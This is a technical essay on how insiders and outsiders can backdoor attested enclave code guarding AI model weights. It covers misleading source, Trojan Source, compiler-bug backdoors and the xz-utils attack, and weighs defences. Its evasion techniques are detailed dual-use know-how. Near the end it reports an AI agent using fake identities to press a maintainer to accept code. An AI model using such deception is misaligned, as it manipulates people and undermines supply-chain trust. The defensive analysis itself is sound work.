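# Compiler, dependency and toolchain subversion of attested enclave code

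## Harmful code that passes source review

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. To prevent theft, a developer can keep the weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to an enclave, a process or virtual machine whose memory the hardware shields from the machine's operator. The hardware computes a measurement, which is a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the enclave's image, the code and configuration it has loaded. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement of this measurement so that another machine can verify it. The developer's key service compares the measurement with a reference value, the measurement of an image the developer approved earlier, and releases the key if the two match.

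A match shows which code is running but not that the code is harmless, so the developer still has to decide which code to approve. In practice, people base that approval on reading the source code or the changes to it. An insider with commit rights, or an outsider who has spent a year or two earning them, therefore needs source code that leaks the weights without reviewers noticing.

David Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), uses the term "maliciously misleading code" for source that looks correct but does something harmful. Wheeler describes a test of whether a compiler's binary corresponds to its source, and he warns that a match doesn't protect against such code, because the harm is in the source itself. A match does let reviewers look for the harm in readable text, but whether they find it depends a good deal on how the attacker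 hid it.

### A flaw that looks like a slip

In 2003 the Linux developers kept the master copy of the kernel in one version-control system, BitKeeper, and a second copy in another, CVS, for people who would not use BitKeeper. Every change in the CVS copy linked to its counterpart in the master. On 5 November Larry McVoy of BitMover, the company behind BitKeeper, noticed a change with no link. According to Princeton CITP's 2013 retrospective, *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*, someone had apparently broken into the CVS server and inserted the change there.

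The change added two lines to wait4, a function that programs call to wait for something to happen. The lines looked like a check that returned an error if the caller passed a certain pair of options and had user ID zero. But the user ID check used a single equals sign, which assigns a value in C, instead of the two needed for a comparison. A program that passed those options therefore received user ID zero, which belongs to root, the account that may do anything. An assignment in C evaluates to the value assigned, here zero, which counts as false, so the function did not return the error and the call continued as usual.

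McVoy missed the flaw even though he already knew that the change was illegitimate and had the two lines in front of him. "Good eyes, I missed that," he wrote in *Re: BK2CVS problem* (2003) to the developer who pointed it out. In the same thread, Szepe (2003) noted an extra pair of parentheses, which would keep the compiler from warning about this typo. The parentheses do not prove intent, because, as a reader points out in the comments under the Princeton piece, the line would not compile without them.

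The missing link exposed the attempt. *An attempt to backdoor the kernel* (2003), a report by the Linux news site LWN, adds that the CVS copy never fed back into the master, so the mainline kernel was not in danger. To reach the mainline kernel, the attacker would have had to get the change past Linus Torvalds or one of his top lieutenants. LWN thought this would be hard because they read the changes they accept, though a forged message from a trusted contributor might have worked.

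An insider's change arrives by the normal route, under a real name, with its approval on record. Commenters on the Princeton piece argued at length over whether a tired programmer could have typed that line, and the best argument for malice was that it had entered the repository through a break-in. Without the break-in, the only evidence would have been one missing character. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) summarises an industry meeting where participants from 17 companies agreed that one can infer the intent of a commit only from its outcome, and that bugs and sabotage have the same outcomes. One participant suggested looking at everything a person has committed over time, since a single commit reveals so little. The problem is probably worse for weight theft than for the kernel, because ordinary memory errors often leak data from servers, and a deliberate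 one that exposed decrypted weights would look like any other.

### Source that displays one thing and compiles to another

Reviewers could see the kernel line, but *Trojan Source*, which Boucher and Anderson disclosed in 2021, showed that the text on a reviewer's screen can differ from the text the compiler reads.

The trick relies on Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Because Hebrew and Arabic run right to left, Unicode includes invisible control characters that change the direction in which text is displayed. Editors apply these controls, but compilers generally don't, and read the characters in the order the file stores them. Stray control characters would normally cause a syntax error, but almost every language allows them inside comments and quoted strings, and their effect on the display can continue past the end of the comment or string. By nesting the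 controls, an attacker can rearrange the displayed line almost at will, so that a reviewer sees valid code with a different meaning from the code the compiler reads.

Boucher and Anderson describe several uses of this. Code that looks active can be inside a comment. In their C example, the reviewer sees a check that the user is an administrator, but the compiler treats that check as a comment. Text that looks like a comment can also contain a return statement that runs. In their Python example, a function appears to deduct money from an account but returns before the deduction, so the balance stays at 100 instead of falling to 50 as the reader expects. They built working demonstrations in twelve languages, including C, C++, Rust, Go and Python. Only the compiler for Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts, had even a partial defence.

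A related attack uses two function names that look identical but differ in one letter, with a Latin H in one and a Cyrillic letter of the same shape in the other. It needs no control characters. It worked in ten of the twelve languages, though Rust's compiler printed a sensible warning and GNU's C and C++ compilers reported errors. Invisible characters in function names mostly failed because nearly all the compilers already rejected them.

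Boucher and Anderson contacted nineteen organisations and gave them 99 days; nine committed to a patch. Rust now treats the characters as an error, and GCC, the GNU compiler, warns about them by default. LLVM, the project behind the Clang compiler, put the check in a separate tool, citing performance. The Java team said code editors should handle the problem. GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket now make the characters visible.

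Direction controls are the easiest way past a reviewer to block, because a build script can refuse any file that contains one. This would rarely disrupt legitimate work. GitHub searched more than a billion commits from 2021 for unterminated direction controls, and the search matched 7,444, fewer than eight in a million. Boucher and Anderson classed 98.8% of those matches as false positives, such as badly formed strings in right-to-left languages. The rest included obfuscated JavaScript, a security tool's own test example and two recipients of the confidential disclosure who were trying out the technique in public. A team that writes enclave code in English could reject every non-ASCII character, which would also block lookalike letters. The check has to cover everything that goes into the build, including outside libraries, whose authors may have good reasons to write comments in Arabic.

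### Correct source and a compiler bug

In *Deniable Backdoors Using Compiler Bugs* (2015), Bauer, Cuoq and Regehr add a backdoor to a program without putting any flaw in its source code.

Large compilers always contain bugs. GCC had about 3,200 open bugs of the higher priorities when the paper was written, though many of these could never make it produce wrong code. The paper uses a known bug in Clang 3.3, released in June 2013, that made the compiler compute the wrong value when simplifying a certain arithmetic expression at compile time. Someone else had found the bug by fuzzing (feeding the compiler masses of generated programs) and reported it publicly with a test case a few lines long.

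The researchers put the backdoor in sudo, the Unix tool that decides who may act as root. They changed the code that skips to the next rule when the current one does not cover the user, and presented the change as better debugging output. The new code ran through a chain of macros, one of which contained the arithmetic that triggered the compiler bug, under a made-up comment about a hash function. Under the rules of C, the new code does exactly what the old code did, which the researchers proved with a formal verification tool. But Clang 3.3 miscompiled it into a sudo that made any user root. That sudo built without warnings and passed all its tests. A later Clang, or any version of GCC, produced a sudo that correctly refused the same user.

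A proof about the source can therefore be correct while the binary still gives everyone access. The paper claims that nobody without the target compiler could discover the backdoor, even in theory. That seems a little strong, because the bug was in a public database. A reviewer who searched the source for patterns that known compiler bugs miscompile might have recognised this one, though hardly anyone reviews that way.

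They write "We hope not" about whether the patch would pass review, but they expect that a patient campaign of such patches across many projects would occasionally succeed. The sudo backdoor is also crude, since it lets in every unauthorised user, and anyone who tests a Clang 3.3 build will notice. In return, the attacker gets deniability. The backdoor disappears as people stop using the old compiler, so its author can remain a respected contributor without ever having to remove it. In *Defending Against Compiler-Based Backdoors*, Regehr says he has no idea whether anybody does this, but he would want it in his toolbox if he worked on offence for a well-funded security service.

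An attested enclave is an unusually good target for this method. The developer must fix the exact compiler version so that the measurement can be reproduced, and must publish that version if outsiders are to check the build. The attacker needs the same information. Reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same bytes, don't expose the backdoor, because every honest rebuild will contain it too.

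Bauer and colleagues mention two defences. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof of correctness, and translation validation, which they called a research problem in 2015, proves that a compiler made no mistake on one particular program. Cadar, Pina and Regehr (2015), in *Multi-Version Execution Defeats a Compiler-Bug-Based Backdoor*, propose running builds from several compilers side by side and comparing their behaviour, on the assumption that the compilers do not share the bug. This is easy for a program that only writes a text file, but a server needs special system support. An enclave team could get part of the benefit with little effort by building with a second compiler during testing and running the same tests on both binaries. That would have exposed the sudo backdoor if one of the tests tried an unauthorised user.

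A compiler can follow the language standard and still produce insecure code. *Silent Bugs Matter*, a study of 4,827 potential bug reports for GCC and Clang, collected cases where this happened because the programmer had not understood what the standard allows. Compiler developers and users then dispute whose bug it is, which gives a saboteur more deniability.

### How many planted flaws reviewers find

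The cases show that review can fail. How often it fails is harder to say, and the experiments are small.

Ka-Ping Yee wrote Pvote, the user interface software for a voting machine, in about 460 lines of Python, short enough for people to check. He planted bugs in it for a review in 2007. The reviewers were computer security experts looking for flaws, which is about as favourable as review conditions get, but they did not find all of the bugs.

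Ordinary reviewers do worse. In 2013 Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not reliably better. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill was willingness to report problems. Nobody had tried to hide these flaws, and reviewers would probably do worse on flaws that had been deliberately hidden.

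In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent Linux kernel maintainers a handful of small patches under invented identities. Each patch was meant to fix a minor problem while completing a nearby vulnerability. The researchers called these "hypocrite commits", said they had stepped in before any could be merged, and presented the trial as evidence that the attack is feasible. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reviewed the episode in 2021 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that maintainers had caught or ignored every invalid patch. There were too few patches to estimate a detection rate from either account.

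Kernel developers objected mainly that Wu and Lu had experimented on people without their consent, taking up maintainers' time and putting the kernel at some risk. The university's review board had decided that this was not research on human subjects. In April 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, said he would refuse contributions from the university, and Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew the paper. A laboratory could avoid most of these problems by running the same test on its own enclave repository, telling its reviewers that it will occasionally plant flaws, and removing each one before release. It would then know how often its own reviewers miss flaws, which is more useful to it than a miss rate measured elsewhere.

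### What automated detectors add

Tools can be tested on far more cases than people can. The best recent figures come from *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026). Its tool, Lily, detects backdoors from a program's behaviour and uses the source only to show which changed lines caused an alarm. Lily runs the old and new versions of a program on large numbers of machine-generated inputs and records the kinds of request each makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting a process. It raises an alarm when an input produces a combination of requests that the new version does not normally make and that the old version did not make on the same input.

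Lily was tested on 13 open-source programs, with three backdoors from real incidents and ten synthetic ones. It vetted 13 backdoored commits and 432 clean ones, then 50 backdoored releases and 50 clean ones, in twenty ten-minute runs each. Another experiment simulated an attacker who poisons the test inputs Lily uses to learn normal behavior. Lily has a hardened mode designed to counter this attack.

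| Result | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors found | 90% | 83% |
| Found after poisoning | 54% | 46% |
| Found after poisoning, hardened mode | 90% | 84% |
| False alarms | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| False alarms, hardened mode | 2.5% | 18% |

Requiring both conditions keeps the false-alarm rate low. With only one condition, 10% to 14% of runs on clean commits raised an alarm, as did up to 58% of runs on clean releases. At a rate of 0.2%, a repository that takes a thousand commits a year would see about two false alarms, which is manageable for any team. Lily's reports are also short. Even when two releases differed by two million lines, it flagged only about a dozen, all of them relevant.

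The 90% figure can't be assumed to apply to weight theft. The backdoors in the test set run commands, open a root shell or delete a home directory, which makes a program issue requests it never made before. An inference server already reads weights and sends data out, so a backdoor that steals weights might not need any new kind of request. Kokkonis and colleagues concede that a backdoor would escape detection if it always kept to the program's normal pattern of requests, but they consider this hard to achieve in practice. That may be true for the programs they tested, but it is less reassuring for code that normally processes weights and answers queries. The generated inputs also reached only about 32% of the changed lines on average, across 337 commits that changed code. Lily compares versions, so it cannot find a backdoor that was present before Lily was first used.

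Other tools look at the people or the project. Ganz and colleagues, cited by Kokkonis and colleagues, trained a model to flag unusual contributor behaviour in a project's history. It caught 15 of 19 attacks, with false positives averaging 10.75%, or more than a hundred a year in the repository just imagined. Yan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks*, use a language model for part of the work, for instance to spot change requests whose description does not fit the change. They scored 66 important packages of the Linux distribution Debian and rated 53% high-risk on one measure, how little a newcomer has to do to gain a maintainer's powers. The score ranks projects by how easy they would be to infiltrate but does not find backdoors. They checked it against only one real attack, the xz-utils backdoor of 2024. They had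 also drawn their measures of community weakness from that attack, so the good fit is weak evidence that the score works.

A language model that judges whether someone planted a flaw in a change is a different kind of tool, but a buyer should still ask how often it detects planted flaws and how often it raises false alarms on clean changes, the same two measures that Kokkonis and colleagues give. The planted flaws should also be new. The kernel line of 2003 and the sudo patch have been public for years, and any current model has probably been trained on both. Wheeler also raises the possibility of never releasing the detector, so that attackers cannot test their code against it. A laboratory that keeps its review prompts and models private would have nearly the same protection, at least against outsiders.

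### Two approvals and small programs

The usual remedy for a dishonest author is a second pair of eyes. Participants in the summit that Lin and colleagues describe proposed checks by several parties on every commit, and some assume that any commit may be malicious, whoever wrote it. How much a second reader adds depends on whether the readers miss the same things. Suppose that a share *s* of planted flaws is invisible to everyone on the team, and that a single reviewer misses each of the others with probability *q*. Two independent reviewers then miss a flaw with probability

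*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*²

If, for illustration, *s* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.5, one reviewer misses 65% of planted flaws, two together miss about 48%, and five together miss about 32%. Adding reviewers lowers the miss rate towards *s* but never below it.

For some attacks, *s* is close to one. Everyone who opens a Trojan Source file in the same editor sees the same false text, and the sudo patch contains no error for a reviewer to find. Habit also creates blind spots. One summit participant said, "Build scripts is where everyone has blind spots." Test files are another blind spot. Yan and colleagues rated 35% of their Debian packages high-risk for keeping binary files among the tests, where reviewers cannot read the changes.

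Collusion is simpler. If the second approver is in on the plan, the second approval adds no protection. In many firms "two-person" means the author plus one reviewer, so a single bribed or careless colleague is enough. It makes sense to require two approvers besides the author for code that will hold a weight key, and to have someone other than the author choose them from different teams. These rules do not change *s*. But approvals are useful even when the reviewers see nothing wrong, because they leave a record, and a change without one stands out, as the kernel case showed.

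Making the program small reduces *q*, and perhaps *s* to some extent. A reviewer can hold a few hundred lines in mind and insist that every one of them be necessary. Bauer and colleagues admit that an auditor might call their sudo patch needlessly complicated. That objection is a matter of taste in sudo, but a reviewer of a small enclave program can reject code for it without working out what the complication is for or accusing anyone. Requiring every line to be necessary catches flaws the reviewer does not understand, and probably helps more than the extra attention does. Still, Pvote's 460 lines were enough to hide a bug from experts. An enclave that runs a whole model is also hard to keep that small. A team can isolate the part that receives the key, but the software that computes with the decrypted weights can leak them just as well.

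### When a model writes the enclave code

Two-person approval assumes that two people are involved in each code change. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The figure is Anthropic's own and covers its code in general, so the share in security-critical parts may be quite different. Still, any laboratory that has a model write much of its code must decide who counts as the author of a change when applying the two-person rule.

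An employee who asks a model for a patch and then approves it is not an independent reviewer, because they could have steered the model towards a flaw through the wording of the task or the files they gave it. Counting the model as the author would hide this, so it is safer to treat whoever set the task as the author and have someone else approve the patch. An employee who plants a flaw this way also has a more plausible excuse, since "the model wrote it" will often be true and models, like people, introduce flaws by accident. Studying one contributor's commits over time, as the summit participant suggested, becomes less informative when most commits come from the same model at the request of different people.

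If the same model writes and reviews the code, or if two models with similar training do, they should be expected to share blind spots, which means a high *s* in the formula above. A reviewing model from another developer should do better, but it is not known how much better. Yan and colleagues switched the model used in their scoring between GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the ranking of projects barely changed, with correlations above 0.98. They reasonably present this as evidence of robustness, but most of their score comes from simple counts that don't involve a model, so the result doesn't show whether the three models would miss the same planted flaw.

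The display problem also affects coding agents, which run commands as well as write code. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that when an agent asks a person to approve a command to be run as root, the Trojan Source trick can make the command on the screen differ from the one being approved. A filter on the repository will not catch this, so every prompt that asks a person for approval needs the same filter.

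The volume of changes may matter more than any of this. Human reviewers read no faster than before, so a team that merges ten times as many changes has ten times as much to review and, at a constant false-alarm rate, ten times as many false alarms. The enclave repository is one place where a laboratory can accept slower development and merge only what two people have time to read.

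## The xz-utils backdoor of 2024

Between 2021 and 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan rose from occasional contributor to maintainer of xz-utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems install, and then published two releases with a backdoor. Jia Tan is the best-known example of a patient outsider. Most of the attack was in binary test files, and a build script turned it on. It relied very little on the kind of misleading C code that reviewers look for.

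### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin designed the xz file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, and in 2021 he was still maintaining the software unpaid. Russ Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, dates Jia Tan's first patch, which added a settings file for text editors, to 29 October 2021. The second patch, a month later, fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. The patches over the next months also seem fine to Cox, even in retrospect.

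In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining on the mailing list that patches took too long, although Collin had already merged four of Jia Tan's. In May an account named Dennis Ens joined in. Over two months they sent at least seven emails, first demanding that Collin merge patches and later that he be replaced. On 8 June he answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens replied that he was sorry, but that Collin should know his limits and hand the project on. By 29 June Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

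Many of the email addresses never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in data breaches, and Cox thinks they were probably fakes created to pressure Collin. The pressure may have mattered less than it seems, because Collin had mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, before the harshest emails arrived. Collin was short of time, and the attacker was offering steady and competent help.

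Jia Tan then gradually gained control of the project. From 30 November 2022, bug reports went to both Jia Tan and the existing maintainer. By 30 December Jia Tan could commit directly, and on 18 March 2023 they published their first release, 5.4.2. Two days later they changed the settings of OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for fuzzing open-source software, so that it sent them its bug reports for xz. In January 2024 they moved the project's website to a host they controlled. By then, anyone who found something odd in xz would probably have reported it to Jia Tan.

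Some of the groundwork went through the C code. In June 2023 an account named Hans Jansen, with no other history, proposed using ifunc, a feature that lets a library run a little code while a program is loading, normally to pick the fastest version of a function for the processor. Collin reworked the final patch and Jia Tan merged it. Three people appeared to be involved, but Jansen and Jia Tan were probably the same attacker. The change was correct and made sense as an optimisation, but it gave the later backdoor an opportunity to run.

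### The payload and its trigger

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added several binary test files to the public repository. A compression library needs damaged and unusual archives to test its decoder. According to a note in the project's README, written long before Jia Tan arrived, many of these files were made by hand and no better source for them existed. Two of the new files held most of the backdoor in disguised form. When Andres Freund disclosed the attack in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he pointed out that no test in the next release used those two files.

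The trigger came a day later, in the release archive, or tarball, for version 5.6.0. Many C projects add generated files to their release archives that aren't in the repository, mainly a configure script that inspects the machine and prepares the build. Jia Tan's archive contained an altered copy of build-to-host.m4, a standard file used to produce configure scripts. Cox notes that the file's presence was not suspicious, because packaging adds many legitimate files of the same kind.

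When someone built xz from the archive, the altered file extracted a chain of scripts from the test files and ran them. One script checked that the machine was a 64-bit x86 Linux system, that the build used GCC and the GNU linker, and that it was producing a package for Debian or for an RPM-based distribution such as Fedora. If any check failed, the build continued normally and produced a clean library. Freund suspects that the packaging check was meant to hinder investigators, who would often compile the code by hand. If every check passed, the script changed the build instructions so that the compile step unpacked precompiled code from the test files and linked it into liblzma, the library that other programs use for xz compression.

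Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify the server in OpenSSH, the usual software for logging in to a Linux machine remotely, so that it can notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services. The modified server loads the library libsystemd, which at the time loaded liblzma, so all this code shared one process and its memory. As the server started, the ifunc hook ran the attacker's code, which checked that it was inside the SSH server. It then redirected a function used in verifying RSA keys, before the loader made the table of function addresses read-only. Whoever held the attacker's key could then run any command on the machine without logging in. OpenSSH itself does not use liblzma, and Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS don't modify the server in this way, so the backdoor could not reach the server on those distributions.

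### From release to discovery

Debian added version 5.6.0 to its unstable branch on 26 February and to its testing branch on 5 March. From 27 February, Jia Tan was emailing the Fedora developer Richard W.M. Jones to get it into Fedora 40.

Two things then went wrong for the attacker. On 29 February another developer proposed that libsystemd stop loading liblzma as part of a general cleanup of its dependencies, which would apparently have defeated the attack. Systemd merged the change on 5 March. On 4 March, Valgrind, a tool that finds memory faults, began reporting errors on Red Hat's distributions in the function through which the backdoor started. Jia Tan committed a decoy fix on 8 March and the real one the next day, by replacing the two test files. Jia Tan wrote in the commit message that the old files had come from random data and that the new ones used a constant seed so that people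 could reproduce them. Version 5.6.1 came out the same day.

On 28 February, for reasons still unexplained, Jia Tan put a small typo into the test program that the configure script uses to detect Landlock, a Linux feature for confining programs. The test program could no longer compile, so the script always treated Landlock as unavailable and left the protection out. Collin is listed as the committer, and Cox thinks he probably missed the typo. An enclave build should stop with an error when an expected security feature is missing, because otherwise one wrong character could disable it unnoticed.

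On 25 March Hans Jansen reappeared and asked Debian to update to 5.6.1, and other unknown accounts supported the request. Debian updated on 27 March. The next day Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same. Also on 28 March, Freund reported the backdoor privately to Debian and to the distributions' security list.

Freund develops the PostgreSQL database and says he is not a security researcher. Over several weeks he had noticed Valgrind errors and SSH logins that used a lot of processor time. A refused login took 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 seconds without it. He recorded where the program's execution diverged when the backdoor was active, and traced the delay to code that searched symbol tables in memory. At first he thought someone had compromised Debian's package. He went public on 29 March, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert the same day, as The Intercept (2024)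 reported. Debian had already reverted to an older version, and on 30 March it halted its builds to rebuild the build machines.

That was 34 days after the first bad release. According to Freund, the distributions that had adopted it had mostly done so in pre-release versions. Both symptoms he noticed came from flaws in the attacker's work: a slow search and a wrong assumption about the program's memory layout. A more careful version might have reached stable releases.

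*xz backdoor* (Collin, 2024) confirms that Jia Tan created and signed the backdoored archives, and that the trigger was never in the Git repository. The test files are harmless without the trigger, so the project left them in the Git history. The project published clean releases on 29 May 2024.

### Why signatures and rebuilds raised no alarm

Candau's *Upstream package sources* describes the checks Arch Linux had in place. Arch's recipe for the package pinned the 5.6.1 archive with two cryptographic hashes and accepted a signature from either Collin or Jia Tan. Both checks worked correctly, and both passed. The hashes showed that everyone had downloaded the same archive, and the signature showed that Jia Tan had approved it.

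Rebuilding the package didn't help either. In January 2026 Candau rebuilt Arch's package from the same archive and got exactly the same bytes. Within weeks of the attack, Lins and colleagues (2024) had pointed out in *On the critical path to implant backdoors and the effectiveness of potential mitigation techniques* that reproducibility does not help if the build starts from a compromised archive. The Arch example is slightly weak evidence for this because, by Freund's account, the script acted only in Debian and RPM builds, so the binary Candau reproduced was probably clean. But a Debian rebuild should have matched too, with the payload in both copies.

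Lins and colleagues also recommend in-toto, a framework in which named people sign for each step between source and package, so that others can verify that the chain has no gaps. This would have helped with xz only if someone other than Jia Tan had signed for the step from repository to archive. Jia Tan had legitimate authority over that step and would presumably have signed.

Attestation would have failed in the same way. If a developer had built the backdoored liblzma into an enclave image and taken the reference value from that image, the measurement would have matched and the key would have been released.

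### Comparing the archive with the repository

The archive contained the trigger and the repository didn't, so the obvious check is to compare the two. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, considered this check for NixOS, the distribution he helps develop, and concluded that it doesn't really work in practice because archives differ from repositories too often, usually for good reasons. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, regards the difference as a feature because it spares users from generating manual pages and configure scripts themselves.

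A stricter check is to regenerate the archive from the repository with the maintainer's own tools and require the same bytes. If someone had managed this for xz 5.6.0, one file would have been left unexplained. PostgreSQL has made its archives reproducible to allow this check, and *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) describes a project that has done the same for releases of five other programs and libraries, including InetUtils and GNU SASL. An attempt on xz 5.8.1, released after the attack, ran into trouble because some of its files came from a copy of the build tool Libtool with a version label ending in "dirty". That label usually means that someone had changed the copy locally, and an outsider has to guess how. Reproducible Builds (2025) reported in December that the Debian developer Lucas Nussbaum had announced orig-check, a service that tries to regenerate the archives of the projects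 that Debian packages and compares the results with what Debian ships.

Malka proposes comparing the compiled binaries instead of the sources. The archive's extra manual pages and ready-made scripts should not affect the compiled library, so builds from the archive and the repository should produce identical files. He built xz both ways, using GitHub's automatically generated snapshot as the repository version. For a current, clean version, the two copies of liblzma were identical.

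The two copies were also identical for the backdoored 5.6.1. NixOS builds neither Debian nor RPM packages, so the script's conditions were not met and it did not modify the library. When Malka set the environment variable that marks an RPM build, the copies differed. The one built from the archive was 258 kilobytes, compared with 210 for the other, and it contained an extra function, _get_cpuid. He concedes in a footnote that his method would have found nothing on NixOS if he had not set the variable.

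On Debian, the comparison should have worked without special setup, because there the script looked only for a file that every Debian package build contains. An enclave team therefore has to run the comparison with the same environment variables, packaging files and compiler as the release build. A comparison in a simplified test environment could find no difference even though the image that receives the weight key contains the payload.

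The method also needs packages that build reproducibly. Malka rebuilt the basic NixOS build environment as it stood at 17 points between 2017 and 2023, and xz was reproducible every time. At 12 of those points, one or two other packages were not. They were usually the same ones, such as GCC until 2021, so a team would know in advance where it could not use the check. Malka has to assume that the suspect xz, which is already installed during the second build, does not tamper with that build.

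A simpler policy is to build from the repository. Arch switched its xz package to this on 28 March 2024, and Candau argues that readable sources matter more than signatures when a distribution can't have both. NixOS couldn't do the same because it needs xz before it can build the tool that generates configure scripts, so it had to use the archive, which included a ready-made script. Regenerating the configure script from the archive's other files is not a safe substitute. Jia Tan had raised the serial number in the altered file from 3 to 30, probably so that tools that refresh such files would treat it as newer and keep it.

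If every distribution had built from the repository, Jia Tan would have had to commit the trigger in public, where somebody might have noticed it. But the payload had been public for five weeks without anyone asking what it was, and Collin was the only other maintainer. Comparing a build from the release tarball with one from the repository also finds nothing if the attacker commits the trigger there, because the two builds will then match.

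### Keeping test files out of the build

Compiling a library should not require its test data. Pappas and Gazzillo (2026), in *Build Code is Still Code*, generalize this into what they call phase isolation, the rule that each phase of a build, such as configuring, compiling or testing, should have access only to what it needs. They argue that build code gets much less scrutiny than program code, though it has as much power over the result. The Linux kernel's build system has more than 200,000 lines.

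Pappas and Gazzillo's prototype, Foreman, is 177 lines of Python. A developer lists the phases of the build and the directories that each phase must not access. Foreman runs the phases one by one and compares each file's last access time before and after, which shows whether the phase opened it. For xz, they wrote a single rule that the compile phase must not read the test files. On the compromised version, Foreman gave two warnings, which named the two files that held the backdoor. The rule is not specific to this attack, so it would have worked for someone who did not know about the backdoor.

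It is still one attack, and they wrote the rule already knowing about it. They also report that barring the configure phase from the test files too would have raised dozens of false alarms, because that phase does read them. Some of those alarms may have been real, because the code that Malka reproduces from the altered build-to-host.m4 searches the whole source tree for the payload during configuration, which opens every test file. Running Foreman with the stricter rule on a clean release of xz would show which alarms were false.

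Access times are a crude measure because many Linux systems don't update them at every read. An enclave team would do better to trace file accesses from outside the build. The FOSDEM talk *Trust Nothing, Trace Everything* describes similar monitoring in the auditing tool OSS Rebuild, which monitors what a build does and checks whether its output matches.

Pappas and Gazzillo plan a version that runs each phase in a sandbox and blocks forbidden accesses instead of reporting them. A team can get much of the benefit today by deleting test data from the copy of the source that it compiles and running the tests separately. If that breaks a package's build, someone has to find out why, which takes time but is worth doing for code that will share an enclave with model weights. The rule does not stop a payload in a file that the compile phase needs to read.

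### Other signs of the attack

Lily, the tool that compares how two versions of a program behave on generated inputs, would probably have missed this backdoor, which responded only to input that passed a cryptographic check. A fuzzer has practically no chance of generating such input. Kokkonis and colleagues did not test Lily on xz or include xz among the three real incidents they say it would have prevented. They argue that code which fuzzing never reaches stands out in coverage reports, and that this may explain why the attackers interfered with fuzzing. Jia Tan did turn ifunc off in OSS-Fuzz's builds in July 2023, although Cox allows that this may have been innocent. The coverage argument seems weak for xz because the payload went only into Debian and RPM packages, so a fuzzing service that didn't build xz as one of these would not have had the backdoor in its binary.

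A language model did better on the compiled library. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini summarise the differences between liblzma 5.4.7 and 5.6.0, then judge whether the changes were malicious. GPT-5 recognised the backdoor from either model's summaries, but GPT-5 mini recognised it only from GPT-5's summaries and judged the changes benign from its own. The experiment covers a single, very famous backdoor, so it is weak evidence of how well the models would detect new ones.

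Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, looked for warning signs in the behaviour of the people involved. Between January 2022 and June 2024, Jia Tan changed an average of 132 lines per file, against Collin's 47. Jia Tan's standard deviation was 492 lines, so a few huge changes may explain the gap. The final malicious commits came at unusual hours, but so did some harmless ones. Welsh and colleagues also grouped Jia Tan's writing by style and found that two clusters fitted best, which they take as a hint that two people shared the account. This evidence is weak because comparing clusters requires at least two, so the analysis could not have returned just one.

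The behaviour of the other accounts was more telling, because strangers with no record in the project lobbied for a particular person to get commit rights, and two years later strangers lobbied for a particular version to get into Debian. A maintainer can check for this without statistics by looking up what else an account has done. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used fake identities to press a real maintainer to accept code, which the maintainer refused. If agents can do this routinely, maintaining several false identities for two years will take an attacker far less effort than it took whoever was behind Jia Tan, and some of those identities will have a convincing history.

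An enclave team can also delay adopting new versions of its dependencies. A team that waited 60 days, except for security fixes, would never have built either bad release, because Freund found the backdoor before the delay ended. Waiting doesn't help if nobody else examines the new releases in the meantime.

### The same route into an enclave image

An image that serves a model from a confidential virtual machine, an enclave that holds a whole operating system, usually contains much of a Linux distribution, quite possibly including liblzma. It doesn't need an SSH server, and without one this payload would have done nothing. But LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* points out that the attacker would have chosen another route if this one had not been available, and someone who wanted model weights would write the payload for the program that handles them.

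An enclave can be exposed the way the SSH server was, through a library unrelated to its main job. Liblzma had nothing to do with logins, but the SSH server loaded it through an optional notification feature that most administrators had never thought about. Any library in the process that holds the decrypted weights can read them, whatever its purpose. A team should therefore list everything that process loads, including what the libraries themselves load, and remove whatever it can't justify. The change to libsystemd removed liblzma from the SSH server in this way, although its author intended it only as a cleanup.

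An inference repository also has more files that reviewers can't read than a compression library does. These include tokeniser tables, small sets of sample weights for tests, recorded outputs and often compiled code for the accelerator. Like the xz test files, they have an obvious reason to be there. One possible rule would require every binary test file to come with the script that generates it, and the build system to run that script and compare the result with the file. Jia Tan claimed to have generated the replacement files from a constant seed, and under this rule would have had to supply a generator that really produced them. The rule would exclude handmade files, which many of xz's were, so a team would need a short list of exceptions and should keep those files away from the compile step.

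Freund's method would be harder to repeat in an enclave. He attached a debugger and a profiler to a running server, and production enclaves normally block both. The team could run a debug copy of the image, but the xz backdoor stayed inactive when it detected some debugging tools. A half-second delay is also easy to miss in a server that spends minutes loading weights. Recording start-up time, processor use and memory errors separately for each component would help, as would holding a release until someone has explained any change.

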